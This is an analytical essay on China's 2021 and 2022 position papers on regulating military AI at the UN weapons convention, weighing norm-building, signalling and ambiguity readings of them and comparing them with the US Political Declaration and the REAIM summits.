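# How analysts read China's position papers on military AI, compared with the US Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

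## What China's two papers say

China's two position papers on military artificial intelligence are short policy statements that its diplomats submitted to a United Nations weapons convention in Geneva. In December 2021 they submitted the *Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (the 2021 paper), which is about how armed forces develop and use AI. In November 2022 they added the *Position Paper on Strengthening Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (the 2022 ethics paper), which is about AI in general.

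Analysts disagree about what China wanted from the two papers. Some think China wants these rules and would accept them for itself. Others read the papers as signals to the United States and to developing countries, or think the wording is so loose that almost any weapon could comply. Much of the dispute is about a few clauses.

Analysts can compare the papers with two later initiatives. The United States launched its non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. The REAIM summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026.

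### The convention and its consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) aims to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The main treaty has only general provisions, and the bans are in separate protocols, five so far, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The convention has 128 parties, but a protocol binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which outlawed them before anyone had used them, had 111 parties in May 2026. Both party counts come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

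The parties decide by consensus, so any one state can block a protocol or a report by objecting. At the November 2026 review conference, they could not even agree on an agenda.

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action, though states disagree on the exact definition. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses them under the CCW and also works by consensus. In 2021 several delegations, especially India's and Cuba's, objected to most elements of the group's draft report. The Belgian chair had to reissue it as a personal summary, and the review conference that December had little substantive material to work from, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. China submitted its first paper to that conference.

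The group's later mandate, reproduced in CCW (2025), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. The experts agreed on such elements in September 2026. 日本時事新聞 reported that two months later the parties gave the experts until 2028 to turn the elements into a full text, and again left open whether it should be binding.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to these weapons. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants (distinction), avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain (proportionality) and take care in planning and carrying out attacks (precaution). Human control has no such settled meaning. At its most basic, it means that people keep authority over the use of force. One state may think this requires an officer's approval for each strike,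 another an operator who can intervene, and a third only a commander who sets the mission's limits before launch. In *Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability*, Acheson and Pytlak (2022) saw agreement emerging on many aspects of control after GGE discussions in June 2022. States were still divided over whether the rules should be binding or voluntary.

A position paper has much less legal force than a protocol. It sets out one government's views for other governments. States don't vote on it, and it places no legal duty on any of them, including the one that issued it. Neither Chinese paper provides for inspection, reporting or complaints, so outsiders can judge whether a state is following the advice only from what its conduct happens to reveal.

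### The 2021 paper

China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented the paper on 13 December 2021, the opening day of the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Li called it China's first proposal on regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) has a brief introduction followed by eight headings, each with one paragraph.

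On strategic security, which comes first, China asks states, "especially major countries", to develop military AI prudently, to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage" and to prevent miscalculation, escalation and damage to the strategic balance. A breach would be very hard to identify, because the text gives no measure of advantage and a government could pursue a large lead while denying that it was "absolute". Li, the envoy, used the same qualifier in Geneva when opposing the use of AI to seek "absolute military superiority", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*.

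On military policy, China assumes that countries will go on developing advanced weapons and strengthening their "legitimate defense capabilities", but says they must never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. It also opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty or territorial security. Even when an invasion is obvious, AI's role in it may stay hidden, and governments that start wars tend to call them defensive. The paper also gives no test for "hegemony", which is a political accusation.

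China asks states to make sure that new weapons and methods of warfare comply with international humanitarian law, to reduce collateral casualties, and to prevent misuse and indiscriminate effects. This adds little to states' existing duties. China does not name distinction, proportionality or precaution in this paper, though it did the following summer in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). Outsiders can find some evidence of whether states comply, since a strike on a hospital, for example, leaves wreckage and witnesses, though these may not reveal whether software or a person picked the target. The ethical standard is "national or regional ethical norms", so a state can set the norms it is held to.

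The fourth heading, technological security, contains the only three uses of "must" in the document. Relevant weapon systems "must be under human control", and states must also make an effort to keep "human suspension at any time" possible. China thus requires control outright but asks only for efforts toward suspension, meaning a person's ability to halt a weapon already in operation. The paper does not define control or "relevant" systems. Read literally, though, "at any time" is a demanding standard, which a drone could not meet if jamming had cut its radio link.

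Outsiders could hardly tell whether a state was complying with either half. The same aircraft may fly under remote control one day and choose its own targets the next, after a software change. To check, an inspector would need the code, the logs and the operating orders. The third "must" concerns the security of AI data. China adds that states should restrict the military use of such data, but doesn't specify which data or how far.

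The elements that the GGE agreed on in September 2026 are worded more exactly. They call for a responsible human chain of command and suitable limits on an operation's scale, target types, duration and area. 日本時事新聞 reported that they also include a means of stopping or disabling the weapon, but only where feasible. The experts of all the participating states therefore hedged on suspension too.

On research and development, China asks for "self-restraint", for a human as "the final subject of responsibility", and for accountability mechanisms and operator training. It also asks for "necessary" human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, given the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics. That qualification lets each state decide how much interaction is necessary. Outsiders cannot see whether a secret laboratory is exercising restraint. Accountability mechanisms are easier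 to check, because a government can publish its directives and training rules, and outsiders can notice if it has not.

Risk management and control covers stricter regulation by tier and category, research into AI's risks, measures against proliferation and a request to avoid the "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences. Outsiders could dispute for years whether a deployment was premature. Proliferation is easier to observe, since weapons that one state sells to another tend to appear at arms fairs, in parades or on battlefields.

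The last two headings concern diplomacy and trade, where states act largely in public. On rule-making, China asks countries to uphold multilateralism, to talk with companies, researchers and international organisations, and to work towards "a universal international regime" with norms that rest on broad consensus. Anyone can compare these commitments with how a state votes, what it endorses and which drafts it blocks. On international cooperation, China wants developed countries to help developing ones govern AI. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security", and it wants countries to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology. A breach would be easy to find, because governments publish their export controls. China names no country here, but the clause mainly affects states that restrict the sale of advanced technology.

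An outsider can therefore check compliance fairly well for the requests about diplomacy and trade, but hardly at all for those about the weapons themselves. That alone does not show whether China meant the requests, because any government, sincere or not, could have written a brief statement of principles that doesn't mention verification.

### The 2022 ethics paper

Xinhua (2022) reported that Li submitted the second paper on 16 November 2022, at a meeting of the CCW's parties. The official text is on the website of the arms control department of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The department's list of positions, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, dates the same paper 17 November.

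Very little of China (2022) concerns weapons. It recalls the 2021 paper and then makes its points under four headings: regulation, research and development, utilization and international cooperation. Nothing under these headings mentions weapons, armed forces or humanitarian law. The opening remarks do warn that misuse of AI could affect "the building of national defense", among many other things, according to the summary in China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022). The headline of that summary mistakenly describes the 2021 paper.

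On regulation, China asks governments to put ethics first, prepare for worst cases, set up early warning and ethics review, and build ethical systems "suited to their national conditions". On research and development, it wants governments to make developers avoid premature use, reduce bias, improve transparency and ensure that AI is "always under the control of humans". This requirement for human control is the closest the paper comes to the weapons debate, and it has no suspension clause. On use, China asks governments to protect privacy, arrange compensation and prohibit uses of AI that "run counter to laws, regulations, ethics and standards", most of which are already forbidden. On international cooperation, it returns to the trade theme of 2021 and opposes "exclusive groups" and "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development.

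Breaches of the 2022 paper would often be easier to find than breaches of the 2021 paper, because laws, review boards and compensation schemes leave a public record. But a government would be judged largely by standards it had set for itself, and the record would contain nothing about its armed forces. *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2022) reports that Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, introducing the 2022 paper to reporters, also described it as covering the supervision, development and use of AI and international cooperation.

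"China's 2022 paper" could mean either the ethics paper or the working paper that China submitted to the GGE that summer, which the UN issued on 9 August. The working paper is entirely about autonomous weapons, and in it China proposes to ban some of them and regulate the rest.

### The submission of April 2025

In 2024, UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 invited states to comment on military AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded with *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which addresses many of the same topics as the 2021 paper but differs in some revealing ways.

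| Subject | 2021 paper | April 2025 submission |
|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | No seeking of "absolute military advantage" | Same phrase, with "through AI" added |
| Human control | Weapon systems "must be under human control" | Same requirement |
| Halting a weapon | Efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time" | Absent |
| Responsibility | Human as "final subject of responsibility", plus an accountability mechanism | Same phrase, no accountability mechanism |
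| Premature use | States should avoid it | Absent |
| Human rights | Absent | Military AI should respect "human dignity and human rights" |
| Testing | Better capacity to assess AI security | A testing and assessment system based on risk levels |
| International rules | "A universal international regime" | Governance frameworks with broad participation, and a "due role" for the UN |
| Technology barriers | Against "overstretching the notion of national security" | Absent, though risk measures should not hinder innovation |

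The missing suspension clause matters most for the weapons debate because it was China's most concrete request in 2021. The clause is also absent from the Chinese original, so translation does not explain the omission. *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件* asks states to ensure that people control the relevant weapon systems but does not mention halting them. China also defined control no more precisely in 2025 than in 2021.

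The 2025 paper is also softer in tone than the 2021 one, both on the weapons and on China's rivals. In the introduction to the 2021 paper, China warned of "serious harms or even disasters" from military AI. In 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs wanted states to assess the technology "objectively", give security and development equal attention and maximise the benefits. The complaint about national security, the 2021 paper's sharpest criticism of governments with export controls, no longer appears.

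None of this means China has withdrawn either paper. The 2025 submission cites the 2021 paper and lists all eight of its subjects, but doesn't mention the ethics paper. That November, China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW named both the 2021 paper and the ethics paper as the government's proposals for regulating military AI, and called the convention "the most appropriate forum" for discussing lethal autonomous weapons.

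## How to weigh the three readings of the papers

Analysts read the position papers as sincere attempts to build norms, as signals to other countries, or as deliberately ambiguous. On the last reading, China kept the wording loose so that it could support a rule in public while keeping its military options open.

Few of these analysts examine the two papers closely. The 2021 paper drew some short commentaries, but the longer arguments concern China's statements on autonomous weapons since 2016 or its AI diplomacy in general. The 2022 ethics paper drew very little comment. State media reported it, for example in the Global Times' *China calls for strengthening AI ethical governance*, and China Justice Observer summarised it without judging it.

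### The norm-building reading

The fullest defence of the ethics paper came from Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng (2022), in *China responsible on AI ethical governance*, linked it to China's existing domestic rules, including ethical norms for AI, a personal information law and regulations on recommendation algorithms. On this account, China was asking other governments to do what it already did. The regulations on algorithms are backed by fines and other penalties, according to Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*. But all of Zeng's examples are civilian, so they are a poor guide to how the PLA, China's armed forces, would treat a limit on weapons. Zeng also belongs to the state committee that issued the ethical norms.

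China Daily's commentary *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021) similarly defended the 2021 paper. It praised "China's sense of responsibility as a major country" and accused the United States of using military AI to maintain hegemony. China Daily is a state newspaper, and its commentary follows the position paper almost clause by clause, so it does not count as independent Chinese opinion. Chinese-language coverage such as Huanqiu's *中国就规范人工智能军事应用发声!* likewise relays Ambassador Li Song's own account.

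Independent Chinese-language assessments of either paper are hard to find, especially critical ones. The closest is a Tsinghua University report on AI security governance, Zhu and Su (2023), *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*. Zhu and Su responded to a Pentagon official's complaint that China and Russia had not publicly stated how they ensure that military AI works safely. They argued that the United States has more technology, management experience and combat use, so its military rules come sooner than other countries'. This argument defends China but concedes that it was behind, and Zhu and Su did not offer the 2021 paper as an answer to the complaint.

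Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that published the report, gives a better reason to think China might want rules. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China, Xiao warned in May 2026 that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Xiao thought a sweeping US-China framework unrealistic and preferred narrow measures, such as scenario exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick (2024) found that Chinese defence experts also worry that AI will make military crises harder for Beijing to control. A government with that worry would benefit from restraint on both sides, whatever its views on ethics.

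The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that China has long been willing to engage on AI governance. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders and scholars but includes neither position paper. The most concrete military item is the 2024 agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Most of the rest are speeches, which are weak evidence of willingness to engage because a government that cared only about its image would make them too.

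Defenders can answer that China has made most of the same requests for years, though it dropped the one for human suspension in 2025. They can also point to research by Iain Johnston showing that China after Mao joined some arms control treaties that constrained it. Elsa Kania, a US specialist on the PLA, cites this research in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), even though her article is the main source for the ambiguity reading.

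If the norm-building reading is right, China should eventually accept a rule that requires it to give something up. It should also tighten its definitions when other states ask, publish the PLA's rules on autonomous weapons, and support texts it agrees with even when another government drafted them.

### The signalling reading

Megha Pardhi, who studies the PLA at the Takshashila Institution in India, was sceptical of the 2021 paper. In Asia Times that year, she argued that China wanted to look like a responsible power and to shape the debate early. She thought it was probably acting out of fear that it could not catch up with others or that its own systems were not good enough. She also expected negotiations to be slow, which might give the PLA time to improve its AI before any rule applied. She added that the paper's caveats could make regulation meaningless because so much AI has both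 civilian and military uses.

Chinese military writing gives some support to the point about fear. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's CSET, uses 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to set out the obstacles that defence experts saw in developing and deploying military AI. But a weaker military has good reason to want rules that restrain a stronger one, so this evidence fits the norm-building reading equally well. Pardhi's argument from vocabulary is less convincing. She infers from the word "proliferation" that China regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction, but diplomats also speak of the proliferation of small arms.

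Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, discuss China's AI diplomacy as a whole rather than the two papers. They argue that China has gained ground in developing countries by talking about development and "inclusiveness", and that it stands to benefit even if its engagement has been "more performative than substantive". They also see a commercial benefit, because Chinese companies can export AI models more easily where Chinese standards spread. A weapons convention offers no such commercial benefit, though the 2021 paper does appeal to the same developing countries.

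Qiao-Franco and van Beek deal more directly with the 2021 paper. They place it among statements in which Chinese ambassadors made thinly veiled criticisms of Washington after the US imposed trade sanctions and blacklisted Chinese AI firms. They say that two other Chinese initiatives, on AI and on data, help China claim the moral high ground without making strict commitments. But they think China's diplomacy is partly defensive, because its leaders fear that Western powers are trying to contain it.

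Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, made the accusation most directly in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a 2022 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS. He argued that China was winning credit for proposing dialogue while avoiding the burdens of taking part.

However, governments advertise policies they believe in as well as ones they don't, so wanting credit for a policy does not make it insincere. Zhu and Su make a similar accusation against the United States, saying it promotes "responsible AI" to gain prestige in rule-making. Supporters of the signalling reading therefore need cases in which China could have acted on its words and chose not to.

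If the papers were mainly meant to improve China's image, we would expect China to focus on large public forums, avoid commitments that outsiders could check, and time its statements to embarrass Washington. It has timed a statement this way at least once. In March 2026, a defence ministry spokesman responded to reports about the US military's use of AI by calling for humans to lead military AI, according to MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026).

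### The ambiguity reading

Kania based her argument on two papers that China submitted to the CCW before the 2021 paper. In December 2016 China said it supported "a legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems) and named the protocol on blinding lasers as a model. Its April 2018 paper left this out and referred instead to applying general legal norms. A few days later, on 13 April, the delegation announced that it wanted a new protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban would cover only use, so states could still develop and build them. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

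The move from 2016 to 2018 is smaller than it appears. The 2016 sentence also refers to "use", and the blinding laser protocol bans use and transfer but not development. The definition in the 2018 paper matters more. China described lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, pointed out that no military seems to want such a weapon. Since 2011, the PLA's dictionary had defined an "AI weapon" more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. China's diplomats were therefore offering to ban only a small part of what its armed forces had in mind.

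In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher at a Cambridge University forum, notes that China supports a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states have agreed on definitions and scope. China can block that agreement under the consensus rule, so it could postpone a treaty indefinitely without ever opposing one. In *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), Yuan also finds Chinese positions "ambivalent" and reports that analysts think China wants maximum flexibility.

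China never promised to stop building these weapons, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to treat the PLA's development of them as proof that China is insincere. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, described military AI as an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Allen asks why Chinese companies export weapons that they openly advertise as capable of lethal autonomy if China supports a ban. *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021), from the technology site The Next Web, makes a similar complaint about the 2021 paper and calls it "gibberish". Other major powers are developing such weapons too, and by 2018 the United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom had all rejected proposals for a ban.

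Critics have a stronger case when they object to how little the ban would cover. The five countries that rejected a ban were criticized for it, while China got credit for supporting one without giving up anything the PLA is known to want. China's defenders can reply that a narrow ban is better than none, since a broad one has no chance where any state can block it.

Mako forecasts small concessions on wording and no real shift in policy. More generally, if the ambiguity reading is right, China will probably support broad principles, resist exact definitions and prefer that each state supervise itself.

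### A drone swarm under the 2022 working paper

In its 2022 working paper, China used the same five characteristics to divide autonomous weapons into two classes. States would prohibit "unacceptable" weapons, which have all five, and regulate "acceptable" ones. The list is open-ended ("include but not limited to"), and each added characteristic would narrow the ban.

Suppose an operator launches twenty armed drones to destroy armoured vehicles in a defined area. The drones search, choose targets and attack without further approval, but the operator can recall them at any time.

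| Criterion | What it means in the working paper | The swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough lethal payload and means | Met |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Not met, because the operator can intervene |
| Impossible to terminate | No way to end the operation once it has started | Not met, because the operator can recall the drones |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Not met, because the drones look for armoured vehicles |
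| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its functions beyond human expectations | Not met, because the software stays the same in flight |

The ban covers only weapons that meet every criterion, and the swarm fails four. Even if the drones learned unpredictably and attacked anything that moved, the ban would not cover them if they had a working recall button. Humanitarian law would still forbid their use, but the new ban would add no further restriction.

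The original swarm probably counts as acceptable. China allows weapons in that class a high degree of autonomy if they comply with humanitarian law and people can suspend them at any time. Each country would decide for itself how to regulate them. If jamming blocked the recall signal, the swarm would no longer count as acceptable, but it would not be unacceptable, because it would still be selective and would not evolve. China does not say what should happen to weapons that fall between the two classes.

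All three readings can explain why the ban doesn't cover the swarm. The norm-building reading is that China began with a ban that every major power could accept and proposed human control for everything else. The signalling reading is that China wanted to stand with the states that favour a ban without limiting its own military. The ambiguity reading is that China chose the definition to protect weapons like this swarm.

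The example therefore cannot settle the dispute. China's response to a proposal to ban weapons with only two or three of the characteristics would be better evidence. Mako reports that China kept the cumulative test unchanged through the GGE's 2025 sessions, which counts somewhat against the norm-building reading.

### Whether the foreign ministry speaks for the PLA

China's diplomats wrote to the CCW about weapons they do not control. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party and not to the government. Xi leads both, but the foreign ministry still cannot easily make commitments on the PLA's behalf. Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, revealed in 2022 that the Pentagon had twice asked the PLA to discuss the risks of military AI. The PLA refused both times to put the subject on the agenda.

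The PLA's reluctance to discuss AI with the Pentagon is the best single piece of evidence for the signalling reading, because China was publicly calling for dialogue. But that reluctance is not limited to AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Year in Review* (2022) records that China withdrew from all military contacts with the United States later in 2022. Bresnick adds that Chinese officials often decline to use communication channels with the United States in a crisis. A government could also accept a UN rule and still refuse private talks with its main rival.

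China's Ministry of National Defense has since adopted the diplomats' language. On 30 November 2023 its spokesman, Wu Qian, cited both position papers when a reporter asked about China's policy, and said that weapons should always remain under human control. The ministry published his answer as *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023). This shows that the military's public representatives support the papers, but the Central Military Commission, not the ministry, commands the troops.

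The commission's newspaper, the PLA Daily, takes the same position on human control. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) used keywords to count the newspaper's articles asserting that human commanders have final authority over AI. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, growing faster than the newspaper's coverage of AI overall. Lim treats this as evidence of "institutional commitment" but not of sincerity, since the newspaper prints only what the institution authorises. Lim also doubts that the commitment will last, because Xi has purged experienced commanders and may be looking to AI to compensate for their loss.

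The PLA has its own reasons to want human control. Kania argued that its command culture is so centralised that it hesitates to give officers much independence, let alone machines. The Party also expects loyalty, and a Chinese chatbot went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

Outsiders lack a PLA rulebook. The Pentagon has a public directive on autonomous weapons, but in 2020 Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent. International law requires China to review the legality of new weapons, but Mako found in 2026 that China disclosed very little about how it does this. The PLA has publicly accepted the principle of human control, but outsiders cannot tell what it requires of an officer about to launch a swarm.

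### Where the readings overlap

More than one reading can be right. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, mapped the domestic debate through official, military and academic sources. They found that Chinese writers seriously debate the ethics of military AI, and that China also uses ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation with national security. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*, likewise attributes several aims to China: to support its account of a peaceful rise, to legitimize its own autonomous weapons, and to limit more advanced American ones.

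A single clause can serve all of these aims. China may want human control because the Party fears losing command of its forces, promote it in Geneva because most states like the idea, and leave it undefined because the PLA has not decided how much autonomy it will need. The foreign ministry could also sincerely favour a rule that the PLA would resist.

The overlap between the readings makes some of China's behaviour hard to interpret. If China abstained on a resolution calling for a treaty, for example, it could be protecting its image, its options or both. A vote in favour would be more informative if the treaty might restrict weapons that the PLA is building.

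## How the papers compare with the US Political Declaration

If China wants the rules it proposed in 2021, it has reason to support similar rules that another government drafts. The United States launched the Political Declaration, which contains similar rules, on 16 February 2023 at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague. The Declaration is a two-page list of good practices for armed forces that use AI, followed by commitments to carry them out. States join by endorsing it, which creates no legal duty.

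The US Political Declaration covers much more than weapons. In their paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that "military AI capabilities" also include intelligence software, decision aids and even payroll systems. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the Declaration. Jenks, who advises the US Army's chief lawyer, did not, but both worked for the government that wrote it, and they say they want to promote it.

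### From twelve measures to ten

The February text had twelve measures, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists in full. No other government publicly endorsed that version. US officials then negotiated the wording. The November text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten measures and six closing commitments.

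The drafters removed two measures from the list. One asked states to keep discussing military AI. The drafters moved it to the closing commitments, although Depp (2024), a researcher at a Washington think tank, wrote in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that they had abandoned it. The other, which they deleted, asked states to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Depp explains that many signatories thought they would legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. The US and China later accepted the principle in the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, as recorded in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

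Other changes attracted less comment but matter more for the comparison with China. The February text called for military personnel to exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment". The November text kept "appropriate care" but dropped the reference to human judgment. The February text also called on states to design their systems so that they could disengage or deactivate any that behaved in unintended ways. The November text mentions deactivation only as an example of a suitable safeguard. China similarly weakened its position when it left the human ability to suspend a system out of its 2025 submission.

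Some of the changes strengthened the text. States should now train users to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and consider how AI could help protect civilians.

### Who endorsed it, and what remains of it

Thirty-two states had endorsed the revised Declaration by 1 November 2023, according to Steene and Jenks. The number reached 45 on 13 November and 54 by March 2024. More than half of those 54 were European, but Libya, Malawi and Singapore had also joined. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024) names Israel and Ukraine among the later additions. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, counted 58 endorsers at the end of 2024.

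China did not endorse the US Political Declaration, although reports occasionally say that it did. The mistake probably comes from the Hague summit, where China endorsed a separate and much less detailed call to action. The American Society of International Law's *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) distinguishes between the two documents.

In March 2024 the State Department hosted the first plenary meeting, with 161 participants from 60 countries. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that they planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. One group would cover testing and safeguards, another training and documentation, and the third legal reviews, senior oversight and bias. The agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's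 approach, including ethical principles it adopted during Trump's first term, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The endorsers expected to meet again in 2025.

The Declaration process stopped after Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and accepts "any lawful use" as the limit. The Declaration has no end date, so the endorsements presumably still stand, but the US no longer leads any work on carrying it out. The US still prefers voluntary guidelines to binding rules on autonomous weapons, as IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported in November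 2026.

### Point by point

China's 2021 paper is mostly about how states should behave towards one another, while the Declaration is mostly about how a defence ministry should build and manage its systems.

| Subject | China's 2021 paper | Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Strategic balance, hegemony, arms racing, rule-making | Design, testing, training, oversight |
| Human involvement | Weapon systems "must be under human control" | A "responsible human chain of command and control"; trained users who can judge the context |
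| Halting a system | Efforts to ensure suspension "at any time" | Safeguards, with deactivation as an example |
| Humanitarian law | New weapons should comply | Same, with legal reviews as one way to ensure it |
| Testing | Better capacity to assess AI security | "Appropriate and rigorous" testing throughout a system's life |
| Legal form | One government's proposals, with a universal regime as the goal | Non-binding commitments that other states can endorse |
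| Forum | The CCW, a UN convention | A US-led group outside the UN |
| Follow-up | No meetings of its own | One plenary and three working groups, stopped in 2025 |
| Trade in technology | Against "man-made barriers" and broad national security claims | Nothing |

The two entries in the trade row address different subjects. The February text asked endorsers to discuss how they would apply the measures when exporting military AI. That provision concerned the seller's responsibility for a weapon, while China was objecting to governments that refuse to sell advanced technology. Neither version of the Declaration mentions such export restrictions, some of which the United States imposes on China.

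China and the US agree on several points about managing military AI, despite their rivalry. Both want humans to remain responsible for what the systems do, operators to receive training, and precautions to apply from research through to use. Both also protect their freedom to keep developing military AI. China wrote of "legitimate defense capabilities", and a US fact sheet reproduced by Steene and Jenks states that the Declaration preserves the right to self-defence.

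Neither the Declaration nor China's 2021 paper forbids a swarm of twenty armed drones that an operator can recall, but they differ on how it should be controlled. Under the Declaration, senior officials would oversee its development, engineers would test it for its defined use against armoured vehicles, and operators would learn its limitations. The 2021 paper is less specific about this preparation but stricter about the drones in flight, which the operator should be able to suspend at any time. If jamming cut the radio link, the swarm would fall short of China's request. It could still satisfy the Declaration if the drones had another safeguard, such as turning back when they lost contact.

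Each government arguably made its strongest demands on points that suited its own armed forces. The Pentagon already had rules on testing and review, and the PLA's centralised command gives it reasons to want a person in control.

### The same test for both governments

Critics doubt China's sincerity because its proposals cost it little, use elastic terms and win it credit. The Declaration has the same weaknesses.

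Analysts disagree about how much the Declaration restricts the US military. Depp found that the February draft essentially restated existing US policy. Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as an example of the senior oversight that the Declaration asks for. The directive requires senior officials to review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Steene and Jenks also trace the Declaration's measure on bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles. Charlie Dunlap, a retired major general and former senior Air Force lawyer, thought the Declaration too restrictive because it could stop commanders from using AI in ways that international law allows. In *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, Depp (2023) replied that a weapon that behaves unpredictably is no use to a commander anyway. If Depp is right, a military that wanted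 effective weapons would adopt many of these practices without a declaration, so endorsing it is weak evidence of restraint.

The wording is also flexible. The word "appropriate" occurs nine times in the November text, and each state decides for itself what is appropriate. Only a state's own defence personnel need to be able to audit its systems, and Steene and Jenks say explicitly that the drafters did not intend outsiders to do so.

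US officials also used the Declaration to improve their country's image at China's expense. Before the launch, a senior defence official contrasted the US approach with "the more opaque policies of countries like Russia and China", Defense One reported in *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023). The official also complained that neither country had published its safety procedures. The complaint was fair but narrow, since China had by then published principles, though not procedures. US officials also wanted support from Asia and Latin America and worried that governments there would dismiss the subject as great-power competition. An analyst who treats China's appeals to developing countries as signalling should treat this campaign the same way.

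The United States does better on publication, because outsiders can compare the Pentagon's conduct with its public directive. Endorsers of the Declaration also promised to release "appropriate information" about how they were implementing it. That promise is vague, but the 2021 paper contains nothing similar.

The two countries' persistence is harder to compare. China still cites its 2021 paper, while the US abandoned its process within two years of the revised text. The US reversal shows other states how easily a new administration can drop a non-binding commitment, but it does not prove that the officials who wrote the Declaration were insincere, since voters replaced their government. China has not had to run any meetings or publish any military rules to keep supporting its paper.

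### Whether the Declaration was a substitute for a treaty

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons objected to the Declaration from the start. A Stop Killer Robots official called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", and saw it as an attempt to undermine work on a treaty, according to the American Society of International Law. The suspicion had some basis, since the United States opposed a binding agreement in Geneva and wanted the GGE to produce guidance on applying existing law. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

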